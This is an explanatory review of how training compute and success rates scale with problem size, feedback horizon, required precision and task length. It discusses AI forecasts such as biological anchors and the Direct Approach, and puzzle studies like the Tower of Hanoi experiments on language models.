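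The 10-city data are close to a straight line, so almost any curve fits them, and choosing a formula took some judgement. A power law that rises without limit fails for 20 cities, where the gap visibly levels off. A power law that approaches a ceiling fits better, but it seems to level off slightly more slowly than the measured gap. It also put the ceiling at 0.31 for 10 cities and 0.25 for 20, so the harder problem would eventually have the smaller gap. Weissman and colleagues considered this nonsensical and preferred the exponential formula, which they found the most predictive and which puts the two ceilings in the expected order. Two other, more complex curves brought no visible improvement.

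The argument is reasonable, but the rival formulas fit the data almost equally well, so much of the case depends on extrapolating the curves far beyond the data. For 10 cities, the formulas give ceilings of 0.053 and 0.31 from the same measurements.

The case for some ceiling is much stronger than the case for either number, because it comes from geometry. As dimensions are added, the average distance between two random points approaches √(d/6), which is about 4.1 in 100 dimensions, while the spread of these distances levels off at about 0.24. All tours get longer, but the differences between them do not keep increasing. Weissman and colleagues proved that the gap between a random tour and the optimal one stays bounded however many dimensions there are. Any network that does better than chance must therefore have a bounded gap too. The researchers had to let the network's input layer widen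 with the number of coordinates, and they left this layer out of their count of the network's size. If the input layer became a bottleneck, the network could do worse than the curve.

Whether more dimensions make the problem harder depends on how the gap from the optimal tour length is measured. As dimensions are added, optimal tours keep getting longer while the gap in length levels off, so the gap as a percentage must eventually shrink. With 20 cities, the fits imply that it falls from about 1.5% in five dimensions to about 1.1% in ten.

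### The same curves from a simple search

To find out where these trends come from, Weissman and colleagues repeated the experiments with 2-opt, a decades-old search method that involves no learning. It starts from a random tour and reverses a stretch of it whenever that makes the tour shorter. It stops at a local optimum, a tour that no single reversal can shorten, although a much shorter tour may exist.

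With more dimensions, 2-opt's gap also rose towards a ceiling, at 0.057 for 10 cities and 0.254 for 20, compared with 0.053 and 0.209 for the networks. Because 2-opt needs no training, the researchers could test it in up to 100 dimensions, where the levelling-off is clear. The cause appears to be a property of the problem itself. Extra dimensions pack local optima more densely among the possible tours, so the search gets stuck sooner and on a worse tour, until this effect fades. A small network might have similar difficulty avoiding poor local optima, though the match between the curves does not prove it.

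The comparison also suggests that learning helped much less in higher dimensions. With 20 cities in two dimensions, the fitted gap is under 0.01 for the network and about 0.09 for 2-opt. In ten dimensions it is 0.21 for the network and 0.24 for 2-opt.

The evidence for cities is weaker. When 2-opt ran until it reached a local optimum, its gap grew almost in proportion to the number of cities, with a bend, rather than following a power law as the networks' gap did. A power law appeared only when the researchers stopped each search after a fixed number of reversals, and only once the problems were large enough that every search hit this limit. Larger problems need more reversals, so the same limit leaves their tours further from a local optimum. By analogy, a network of fixed size might have a fixed capacity for improving a tour.

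The exponent of this power law depends on the number of reversals allowed. It was 1.27 with 5 reversals, 1.82 with 20 and 2.09 with 25, so some number was bound to come close to the networks' 1.86. The gaps also differ greatly in size. At 50 cities, the formula for 25 reversals gives about 2.3, more than 30 times the value from the networks' formula. A cruder search that swaps two cities at a time also gave power laws, but like 2-opt it changes only a few legs of the tour per move. The analogy therefore explains how a fixed limit could produce faster-than-linear growth, but it doesn't show that networks work this way.

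If the curves depend partly on the problem, they may differ for other problems. The travelling salesman problem on a flat map is relatively easy for an NP-hard problem, because known algorithms can get within any chosen percentage of the optimal tour in polynomial time. Weissman and colleagues suggest testing vehicle routing next, in which several vehicles share the stops, because the number of cities and the number of dimensions can still be varied independently there.

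## How feedback delay and precision change the training a task needs

Board size and city count measure how large a problem is. Tasks also differ in how long a learner must wait to find out whether it acted well, and in how exact the result must be. The waiting time has mattered most in forecasting, because one influential forecast multiplied the compute needed for advanced AI by this time.

### Horizon length in the biological anchors forecast

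Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI), roughly a model that could make the economy grow ten times faster. Her main formula is

training compute = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, which is the amount of experience a person gets through in one second, or about four words when reading text. P is the number of parameters, and K·P^α is the number of samples the model must learn from, with K about 1,700 and α about 0.8. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in each sample. Cotra, quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, defined it as the amount of data a model must process before its performance shows whether a small change has made it better or worse. That feedback comes almost at once when a model predicts the next word,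 but it might take subjective years when a model writes a whole novel before anyone grades it.

Cotra's central guesses were that the model would use 10^16 operations per subjective second, about ten times her estimate for the human brain, and have 3 × 10^14 parameters. It would then need about 6.5 × 10^14 samples, and the training compute would depend on the horizon as follows.

| Horizon length | Training compute (operations) |
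|---|---|
| 1 second | 6 × 10^30 |
| 1 minute | 4 × 10^32 |
| 1 hour | 2 × 10^34 |
| 1 month | 2 × 10^37 |
| 1 year | 2 × 10^38 |

Lengthening the feedback delay from a second to a month multiplies the estimated training compute by 2.6 million, the number of seconds in a month. For comparison, the largest training run of 2019, for the StarCraft-playing AI AlphaStar, used about 10^23 operations.

Cotra's published medians differ somewhat from this table because she used probability distributions instead of single values. Her medians were 10^31 operations for short horizons (centred on 32 seconds), 3 × 10^34 for medium ones (about 9 hours) and 10^38 for long ones (about a year). She gave these cases weights of 20%, 30% and 15%. The remaining 35% went to other starting points, such as the computation in all animal brains during evolution, and to the possibility that none of her estimates was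 high enough.

She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. It could be long because transformative AI would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution seems to have selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so a training process might also need months or years of experience to compare how well two models learn.

The horizon may be shorter for several reasons. People can reward actions that they expect to help later, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Long-term skills may also be simple enough to need few examples. In Cotra's illustration, an agent must learn to control a complicated body, with feedback at every step, and must also learn that walking left for 10,000 steps brings a reward. If only one example in 1,000 has to be a long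 walk, the average horizon is about 11 steps.

The compute estimate therefore depends heavily on how training divides between short and long skills. One of Cotra's models assigns a share q of the data to skills that take a second, the same share of the remainder to skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes when q is 0.8 and 4.4 years when q is 0.2. The two compute estimates differ by a factor of about 150,000, and she had no measurement of q.

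### A toy task with an adjustable horizon

Compute is proportional to H partly because Cotra defined H as the quantity that data requirements scale with. This leaves open how H depends on something an experimenter can set, such as the delay before feedback. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) tested this in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, a wider study of how agents improve with size and experience.

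They first needed a suitable measure of performance, since game scores rise unevenly. In the shooting game StarPilot, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to reach a score of 5 or 10, but not much more to reach 15 or 20. Hilton and colleagues replaced the score with intrinsic performance, the least compute that a model of any size in the same family needs to reach that score. An agent has an intrinsic performance of 10^16, for example, if the cheapest way to match its score takes 10^16 operations. With N for the number of parameters and E for the number of interactions with the environment, intrinsic performance I followed

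I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

where the remaining symbols are constants fitted separately for each environment. The formula implies that the best model size for a given amount of compute is a power law in compute.

The environments were three games from the Procgen collection, each in an easy and a hard mode; a one-on-one version of the battle game Dota 2; and a toy task built from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. In the toy task, the agent sees a random digit and gets one point for naming it correctly. Each digit is independent of the last.

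Feedback in this task is immediate, so Hilton and colleagues created an artificial delay. They made the training algorithm credit each answer with later rewards as well, and multiplied the weight of a reward by γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1) for every step of delay, where h is the horizon. When h is 1, γ is zero and only the immediate reward counts. When h is 256, γ is about 0.992, so the credit for one answer also depends on the rewards for hundreds of later, unrelated answers.

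1. The later rewards are pure noise. Their combined variance is (h + 1/h − 2)/4 times the variance of one reward, which is zero at h = 1 and about 64 times that of one reward at h = 256.
2. The variance of each training update is therefore a fixed part, which comes from the task itself, plus a part that grows almost in proportion to h.
3. Averaging over twice as many samples halves the variance, so extra data can cancel the extra noise.

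The number of interactions needed to reach a given accuracy should then be close to A + B·h. For 99% accuracy, the measurements followed a line of this form, although less closely at short horizons and for larger networks.

In the toy task, a longer horizon mostly changed the coefficient of the power law between compute and the best model size. The fitted exponent also fell, from 0.80 at h = 1 to 0.66 at h = 256, but Hilton and colleagues attribute this at least partly to large networks that had not trained for long enough at long horizons. Coefficients also seemed to vary more than exponents across the other environments. Dota 2's exponent of 0.76 was close to the toy task's at h = 1, but a model of the same size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2. Switching a Procgen game from easy to hard had no consistent effect on the exponent.

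This supports Cotra's use of the horizon as a multiplier, but data requirements become proportional to h only when B·h is much larger than A. They were still far from proportional in the toy task. By the fitted formulas, the compute budget for which a million-parameter network is the best size grows only about fivefold between h = 1 and h = 256, whereas full proportionality would make it grow 256-fold. Hilton and colleagues considered it unclear whether the fixed part, A, ever becomes negligible for real tasks.

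The toy task also leaves out most of what makes delayed feedback hard. Each digit is independent of the agent's earlier answers, so a mistake never leads to a worse situation, and the agent never has to explore to find its first reward. The digits were equally easy to read at every horizon, so a longer horizon only made it harder for the algorithm to work out which answer had earned a reward, whereas Cotra's H is also meant to cover rare and noisy rewards.

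### From prediction error to length of text

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed a way to estimate the compute needed for long tasks without guessing a training horizon or comparing models to brains. Their employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, calls it the Direct Approach. The method converts a language model's loss into k, the average number of tokens a judge must read to tell the model's writing from a person's.

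1. A model's loss is the entropy of human text, meaning its unavoidable unpredictability, plus a gap G that is due to the model's errors. Barnett and Besiroglu identify the entropy with the floor of the Chinchilla scaling law and the gap with everything above it.
2. Imagine an ideal judge who knows how probable each token would be if a person had written the text and if the model had. After each token, the judge adds the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities to the log-odds that a person wrote it. When a person did write it, the average addition is exactly G.
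3. The judge starts at even odds, where the log-odds are 0, and stops on reaching 90% confidence either way, where they are ln 9 or −ln 9 (about ±2.2). The judge is right nine times out of ten, so the log-odds in favour of the truth end at 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2 = 1.76 on average.
4. The average total equals the average number of tokens times the average addition per token, so k = 1.76/G.
5. People are worse at this than the ideal judge. If a person needs s times as many tokens, k = 1.76·s/G.

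Chinchilla has a gap of about 0.16 under the re-estimated law of Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues. An ideal judge could identify its writing after about 11 tokens. Epoch AI's median guess for s is 53, so a human expert would need about 600 tokens, or a page of text.

The length over which a model can match human writing is inversely proportional to the gap, so doubling that length takes the same 90-fold increase in compute as in Fogelson and colleagues' model. Epoch AI used the average scientific paper, at about 5,600 tokens, as a reference point for transformative work. Matching human writing over that length requires a gap of about 0.017. With Chinchilla's original constants, reaching that gap takes roughly 10^31 operations. Re-fitting the scaling law alone lowers the estimate to about 1.6 × 10^29, more than 50 times less.

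The slowdown s is the weakest input. Epoch AI estimated it by polling its own staff, who put it between about 10 and 290. k is directly proportional to s. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested measuring s by having people try to tell human and machine performances apart.

The link between k and ability is also open to dispute. In a review of the approach, Nuño Sempere identified its central assumption as being that a model can do what an expert does if nobody can tell its work from the expert's. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledged that the reverse need not hold, since a program can play Go superbly in a style no human would use. They therefore treat the result as an upper bound on the compute required. But the bound could be too low for research, because a short paper may rest on months of experiments that its length doesn't reflect. The floor of the scaling law might also reflect the limits of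 one kind of network rather than the true entropy of text. The mathematics assumes that the statistics of language stay the same throughout a text and do not depend on events outside it.

To allow for the estimate being an upper bound, Epoch AI moved the whole distribution towards 10^25 operations, so that 10^31 becomes about 2 × 10^29. Combined with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms, the adjusted distribution gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI and a 10% chance by 2025. In 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis found that reasonable changes to the model's untested inputs moved the median a few decades later.

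### What has happened to the forecasts

Cotra's median date was in the 2050s, which now looks much too late. According to the 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the main error was in the growth rate of effective compute, not in the horizons. Effective compute, which counts both hardware and better algorithms, grew about 10.7-fold a year, whereas Cotra had expected 3.6-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithms, which became three times as efficient each year instead of the expected 1.3 times. Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model had a median of 2043, and with the corrected growth rates it gives 2030.

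A longer horizon also delays the forecast less when effective compute grows faster. A horizon 1,000 times longer delays it by 5.4 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, but by 2.9 years if it grows 10.7-fold a year.

The retrospective also argues that the short-horizon case is now ruled out, because AI agents already handle tasks that take people hours. This does not follow, because the argument relies on a different horizon from Cotra's. It uses the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is how long people take to do the tasks that agents can complete. Cotra's horizon is how much experience a model needs in training before feedback is informative. Models trained mostly on quick feedback might well complete long tasks, and Cotra listed that possibility among her reasons for expecting shorter horizons. The success of current agents is compatible with that possibility,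 but their effective training horizon can't be inferred from the tasks they complete.

Epoch AI's forecast is harder to judge because its median date is still in the future. Its model gave a 10% chance of a change on the scale of the industrial revolution by 2025. No such change happened, an outcome to which the model gave a 90% chance.

### Precision in robot manipulation

In the toy digit task, a longer horizon multiplied the data needed without clearly changing the exponent. Requiring more precision seems to change the exponent as well. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to imitate recorded demonstrations and varied how exact its movements had to be. They define the precision P as the tolerance the task allows, in millimetres, so a smaller P means a harder task. In peg insertion, for example, P is the clearance between a square peg and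 its hole.

At any one tolerance, the failure rate fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations N:

ln(1 − success rate) = a·ln(N) + b

For peg insertion, the exponent a was −0.72 at a clearance of 10 mm and −0.19 at 4 mm, so doubling the number of demonstrations reduced failures by 39% at 10 mm but only 12% at 4 mm.

For a fixed success rate, Xu and colleagues then fitted the number of demonstrations needed as

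ln(N) = m/(P − c) + n

The constant c is the limit precision, the tolerance at which the required data becomes infinite. One value of c was chosen per task for all three target success rates, while m and n were allowed to vary with the target.

| Task | What P measures | Range of P | Exponent a, loosest to tightest | Limit c | R² of precision law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion | Clearance around the peg | 4–10 mm | −0.72 to −0.19 | 2.35 mm | 0.968–0.993 |
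| Stacking slender blocks | Half the width of the base | 4–10 mm | −0.26 to −0.06 | 2.75 mm | 0.985–0.993 |
| Rolling a ball to a target | Radius of the target | 35–200 mm | −0.50 to −0.07 | 20.3 mm | 0.994–0.997 |

R² is the share of variation that the fit explains. For a peg-insertion success rate of 70%, the constants are m = 14.95 and n = 7.55. At a clearance of 10 mm, ln(N) = 14.95/7.65 + 7.55 = 9.5, so N is about 13,000 demonstrations. At 5 mm, ln(N) = 14.95/2.65 + 7.55 = 13.2, so N is about 535,000, or 40 times as many.

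The published fits for individual clearances do not agree with these numbers. The fits give about 6,000 demonstrations at 10 mm and 100,000 at 5 mm, a factor of 16. At 4 mm they give about 700,000, whereas the precision law gives 16 million, a gap too large for rounding to explain.

The shape of the curve is also uncertain. If the demonstration counts come from the individual fits, a straight line against 1/(P − c), with c at 2.35 mm, explains 97% of the variation in ln(N). A power law in P explains 95%, with one fewer constant and no limit at which the data needed becomes infinite. Five clearances are too few to choose between the two curves, but the data needed rises steeply in both as the clearance shrinks. Even under the power law, halving the clearance takes over 30 times as much data.

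Xu and colleagues trained only one policy for each combination of tolerance and dataset size, because each run took about 20 hours on a high-end processor. They extrapolated some of the required values of N and ran all the experiments in simulation. The ball-rolling task showed no clear trend (R² of 0.22) until they enlarged the network, after which R² rose to 0.99.

They also found that c depends on the whole system. Removing the robot's wrist camera raised the limit for peg insertion from 2.35 to 3.85 mm, and varying the objects' starting positions but not their sizes or orientations lowered it to 1.00 mm. Changing the demonstrations mattered almost as much. The original script made two corrective movements at the entrance to the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time at a 5 mm clearance. A more direct script succeeded only about half the time, but its successful attempts were less ambiguous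 to imitate, and training on those alone lowered the limit to 1.27 mm.

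## Puzzles with an adjustable number of steps

A puzzle with more steps can be harder to finish even when each step is as easy as before, because each extra step is another chance to go wrong. This differs from tightening a robot's tolerance, which makes each movement harder. Researchers can study the effect of length almost on its own by adding steps to simple puzzles and testing existing language models on them.

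### From errors per step to length of task

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single error ruins the task. It then completes t steps with probability p^t. Setting this equal to a success rate s and solving for the length gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With a per-step accuracy p of 99%, a model has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693. When errors are rare, the length at 50% success is roughly 0.69 divided by the per-step error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Whatever p is, the length at 80% success is about a third of the length at 50%, and the length at 99% is about one seventieth.

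*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to argue that tests of short tasks can hide progress. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small gain on a single-step test, but it makes the achievable task ten times longer. Each further halving of the error rate doubles the length again, while adding less and less to the single-step score. Fogelson and colleagues point out that cheap models eventually catch up with expensive ones on tests with a maximum score. Task length has no maximum, so the developers with the most compute can keep their lead on that measure.

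The relation assumes that the chance of an error stays the same throughout the task (a constant hazard rate, in continuous time) and that the model never corrects a mistake.

### A running total

Sinha and colleagues tested these assumptions on a task that needs no planning. They gave the model a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. Each turn names one or more of the words, and the model has to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The prompt supplies both the plan and the knowledge, so any failure is a failure of execution, meaning that the model did not carry out the known plan correctly.

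Sinha and colleagues first tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They gave them one word per turn and allowed no written reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having given every total correctly. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which is hard to reconcile with near-perfect first turns. Larger models lasted longer, with no sign of diminishing returns, but the researchers did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per model family. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers, so the difficulty lay in keeping track of a total while doing both.

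Accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on, partly because of the models' own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues showed this by rewriting the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's answers were wrong, then measuring its accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, accuracy was somewhat lower than on the first turn, and it fell further as they added more errors. They call this effect of errors self-conditioning, and they argue that a network trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes. Models with over 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct history almost perfectly but still got worse when it contained errors.

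Self-conditioning means that steps are not independent. But it can't shorten the run of correct answers before the first error, because until then the conversation contains no errors to imitate. The length H is therefore reduced only by the decline that also occurs with a correct history. Self-conditioning matters more when a task tolerates a few errors or lets the model repair them, since one mistake then makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures looked like self-conditioning, though it is harder to tell which steps were correct in those benchmarks.

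The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that write out their reasoning before answering. They were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. This may be because their developers trained them with rewards for correct answers, or because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh at each turn. Showing ordinary models only the most recent turns also helped. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results, because the checking filled up the available context and introduced new arithmetic errors.

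Reasoning also let models carry out many more steps in a single response. Without it, even models as large as DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than about six numbers from the dictionary. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of that model, could add over 100. The table gives the longest lists that other reasoning models summed correctly at least 80% of the time, with the error rate per step that the formula implies.

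| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

A network could in principle add a whole list in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which computer scientists believe a network cannot shorten in this way, and found the same pattern. Without reasoning, no model could reliably multiply even two matrices.

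### The Tower of Hanoi and the claim of collapse

The best-known tests of this kind are in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Apple gave language models four puzzles of adjustable size.

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg. Only one disk may move at a time, and never onto a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.
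- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue pieces swap places along a line by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is present.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, running each puzzle 25 times. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better with fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and beyond a certain size both scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models were near-perfect with five disks and began to fail at seven or eight. Their reasoning grew longer with puzzle size until roughly the point where accuracy collapsed, then became shorter, although they had plenty of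 their 64,000-token budget left. The researchers concluded that the models had not learned to solve problems in a general way.

A sudden fall is weak evidence for that conclusion, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. Suppose a model makes an error on 0.34% of moves, whatever the size of the puzzle:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of solving the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 90% |
| 6 | 63 | 81% |
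| 7 | 127 | 65% |
| 8 | 255 | 42% |
| 9 | 511 | 18% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 3% |

Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a collapse, although the model is exactly as good at each move as before.

A constant error rate per move does not explain all of these results. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50. A constant rate low enough for near-perfect scores over 31 moves would spread the first errors more evenly over all 255. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. It also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few large River Crossing puzzles in training. The number of moves can therefore be used to measure complexity within one puzzle but not across puzzles.

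*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) offered another reason for the difference between puzzles. The next move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, whereas other puzzles require a search. Lawsen also made two objections to the experiment. The first was that the River Crossing tests included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and counted the models' answers as failures. Shojaee and colleagues corrected this mistake by dropping those sizes from their revised paper. The mistake doesn't affect the main result, since most models had already failed at three pairs.

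The other objection was that long solutions run into limits on output. At about ten tokens per move, a budget of 64,000 tokens fits the solution for 12 disks but not 13, and the revised paper leaves out anything larger than 12. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before this limit, and suggests that they ended their answers early rather than running out of tokens. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Stopping early could explain unfinished lists of moves, but not the wrong moves that Shojaee and colleagues found early in the lists.

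Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. In a few trials, they almost always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that they knew the method, which is in many textbooks, but not that they could carry it out themselves for thousands of moves, which is what the Apple experiment tested.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models failed at about the same sizes even when the prompt contained the method. For the Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that the models failed at executing the method. It is much weaker evidence for Checker Jumping, because the method they supplied was a trial-and-error search with backtracking, so a model following it still had to find the solution. *LEAD* (2026) has a better design, in which the prompt gives the optimal strategy for both puzzles and the model writes down the position after every move. This makes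 it easy to distinguish a wrong choice of move from a mistake in updating the position.

Newer models still fail on large enough versions of these puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles that included the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and often fell by more than 50% beyond a size that depended on the puzzle. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. These models are no longer the newest, so accuracy probably now drops at larger sizes.

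Utsho and colleagues argue that a model following a real algorithm would get worse gradually, so an abrupt drop points to pattern matching. This contradicts their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi, which puts the chance of success at p raised to the number of moves. For any constant p below 1, that chance falls steeply as disks are added. They also define the collapse threshold as the size at which accuracy falls fastest. Every falling curve has such a point, so finding one is little evidence of how a model reasons.

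### Errors that build up

The formula with a constant error rate may not have the right shape even for purely mechanical tasks. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, report that it fits poorly, and propose that small inaccuracies in how a network weighs earlier tokens add up over the length of a task. The network gives a wrong answer when their sum crosses a threshold. Their formula has two free parameters, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which an error can plausibly go. When q is 2, the accuracy for a task of length c is

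accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²))

The two formulas differ most for short tasks. Here both pass through 50% at 100 steps:

| Steps | Constant error rate | Errors that build up (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

A model whose errors build up in this way looks flawless on short tasks, then deteriorates quickly as tasks get longer. Extrapolating from its error rate on short tasks would make forecasts for long ones far too optimistic.

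Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with three reasoning models and about 200,000 prompts. In one task, the model had to write the first c moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, with the disks labelled in random order so that it couldn't reproduce a memorised solution. Although the prompt gave a simple rule for choosing each move, accuracy collapsed as c grew, following the formula's curve. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model switched methods between short and long numbers. When the prompt forced the model to use one method, the formula fitted.

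The good fits support the idea that models can fail at long tasks without any failure of reasoning, but they are weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. Raju and Netrapalli fitted r and q separately for each model and task. A version in which the inaccuracies build up more slowly with length fitted about as well, and they preferred their own partly because its values of q were easier to interpret. A change to the multiplication prompt gives some further support. When they had the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit with its place in the number, to make the relevant digits easier to find, it became more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

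### A million moves without an error

If long responses cause errors, one remedy is to split the task into many short ones. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by making a separate call to a language model for every move. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does no extended reasoning. Each call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. Because the calls left out the rest of the history, the model had no long conversation to process and no record of past mistakes to imitate.

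In this set-up, the error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks rose. Shojaee and colleagues, by contrast, saw early errors in larger puzzles. The difference suggests that those errors came from the long response rather than the extra disks, but the comparison is indirect because the models and prompts differ.

A model that makes an error on roughly one move in a thousand would have practically no chance of getting through a million moves in a single pass. Meyerson and colleagues therefore chose each move by a vote among several of the model's answers.

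1. The system samples answers for a move until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same answer. If the right answer has probability p, which must be above 50%, it wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).
2. The chance of getting all s moves right is this number raised to the power s.
3. To keep that overall chance constant as the task gets longer, k has to grow only in proportion to ln(s).
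4. Each move takes about k/(2p − 1) calls. If one call costs c, the whole task costs about c·s·k/(2p − 1), which grows as s·ln(s).

The cost per move therefore rises very slowly with the length of the task. When k = 1, there is no voting and the original formula H = ln(s)/ln(p) applies. Raising the required lead by one vote multiplies the achievable length by about p/(1 − p). The table shows how many moves the system could make with a 95% chance of no error.

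| Required lead, k | p = 99% | p = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 51 |
| 2 | 500 | 51,000 |
| 3 | 50,000 | 51 million |
| 4 | 4.9 million | 51 billion |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes, which comes to about three million calls, and the system made no errors.

They also calculated that assigning m moves to each call multiplies the cost by 1/p^(m − 1), because two samples rarely agree on a long list of moves. If p is 99%, the cost would be about 2.7 times as high with 100 moves per call, and more than 10,000 times as high with 1,000.

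Voting works only if the samples make different mistakes. They mostly did, but one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues discarded any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because very long responses were wrong about 10% of the time. Discarding these responses had little effect on the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Shared mistakes may also explain why voting helped so little when Sinha and colleagues tried it with a Gemma model on the running-total task. In that task, every sample read the same conversation, including its earlier errors.

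The Tower of Hanoi is close to ideal for this method. Its steps are known in advance, and a short description of the position is enough to choose the next one. The model is much more likely to choose the right move than any particular wrong one, and a program can immediately check whether two answers agree. Bookkeeping or converting records one at a time might meet the same conditions. Writing a novel or planning a research project does not, because later steps depend on much of what came before, and two good answers may have nothing in common. Meyerson and colleagues restrict their result to execution and leave open whether the approach can handle tasks that require new ideas. They report promising early results on large multiplications, where the models also had to work out how to split the task.

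Some steps cannot go to a vote because they take place in the physical world. A robot that has dropped a cup can only notice and try again. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, derived how much this helps when a checker judges each attempt correctly with probability α and the robot has up to k attempts per step:

p* = p·α·(1 − r^k)/(1 − r), where r = p·(1 − α) + (1 − p)·α

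Here r is the chance that the checker calls for another attempt, and p* is the chance that the step ends in a real success. If p is 85% and the robot has up to five attempts per step, it has a 50% chance of completing about 4 steps without a checker. A checker that is right 90% of the time raises this to about 35 steps, and a perfect checker raises it to about 9,000. A checker that guesses at random is slightly worse than no checker. More attempts barely help if the checker is imperfect, because it will sometimes accept a failure. The chance of success then still falls exponentially with the number of steps, though more slowly.

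### Whether more reasoning makes up for difficulty

Reasoning raised the number of steps models could complete in the running-total task from a handful to hundreds or thousands. It may help less when a puzzle requires a search, because the number of possibilities can grow much faster than the number of steps. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Microsoft researchers tested nine models on eight kinds of problem, including two NP-hard ones that came in graded levels. They graded the travelling salesman problem by the number of cities, and 3-SAT by the number of conditions per variable. In 3-SAT, the solver has to make each variable true or false so that every condition holds, and each condition involves three variables. Random 3-SAT problems are hardest at about 4.26 conditions per variable, as Utsho and colleagues note, so adding more conditions does not always make a problem harder.

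Models trained to reason at length did better on all eight kinds of problem, but their advantage shrank as the problems got harder. The number of tokens a model used was a poor predictor of its accuracy. On a 2025 mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within three percentage points of each other, although DeepSeek-R1 used at least five times as many tokens. Long responses from a single model were sometimes a sign that it was struggling. Harder problems tend to produce both longer responses and more failures, so this doesn't show that the extra reasoning lowered accuracy.

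The researchers also gave models more attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. Every model improved, and some kept improving with up to 50 times as many calls, but the gains were again smaller on very hard problems. This method assumes a perfect checker. For 3-SAT, a short program can check an answer by testing each condition. For the travelling salesman problem, confirming that a tour is the shortest can be about as hard as finding it.

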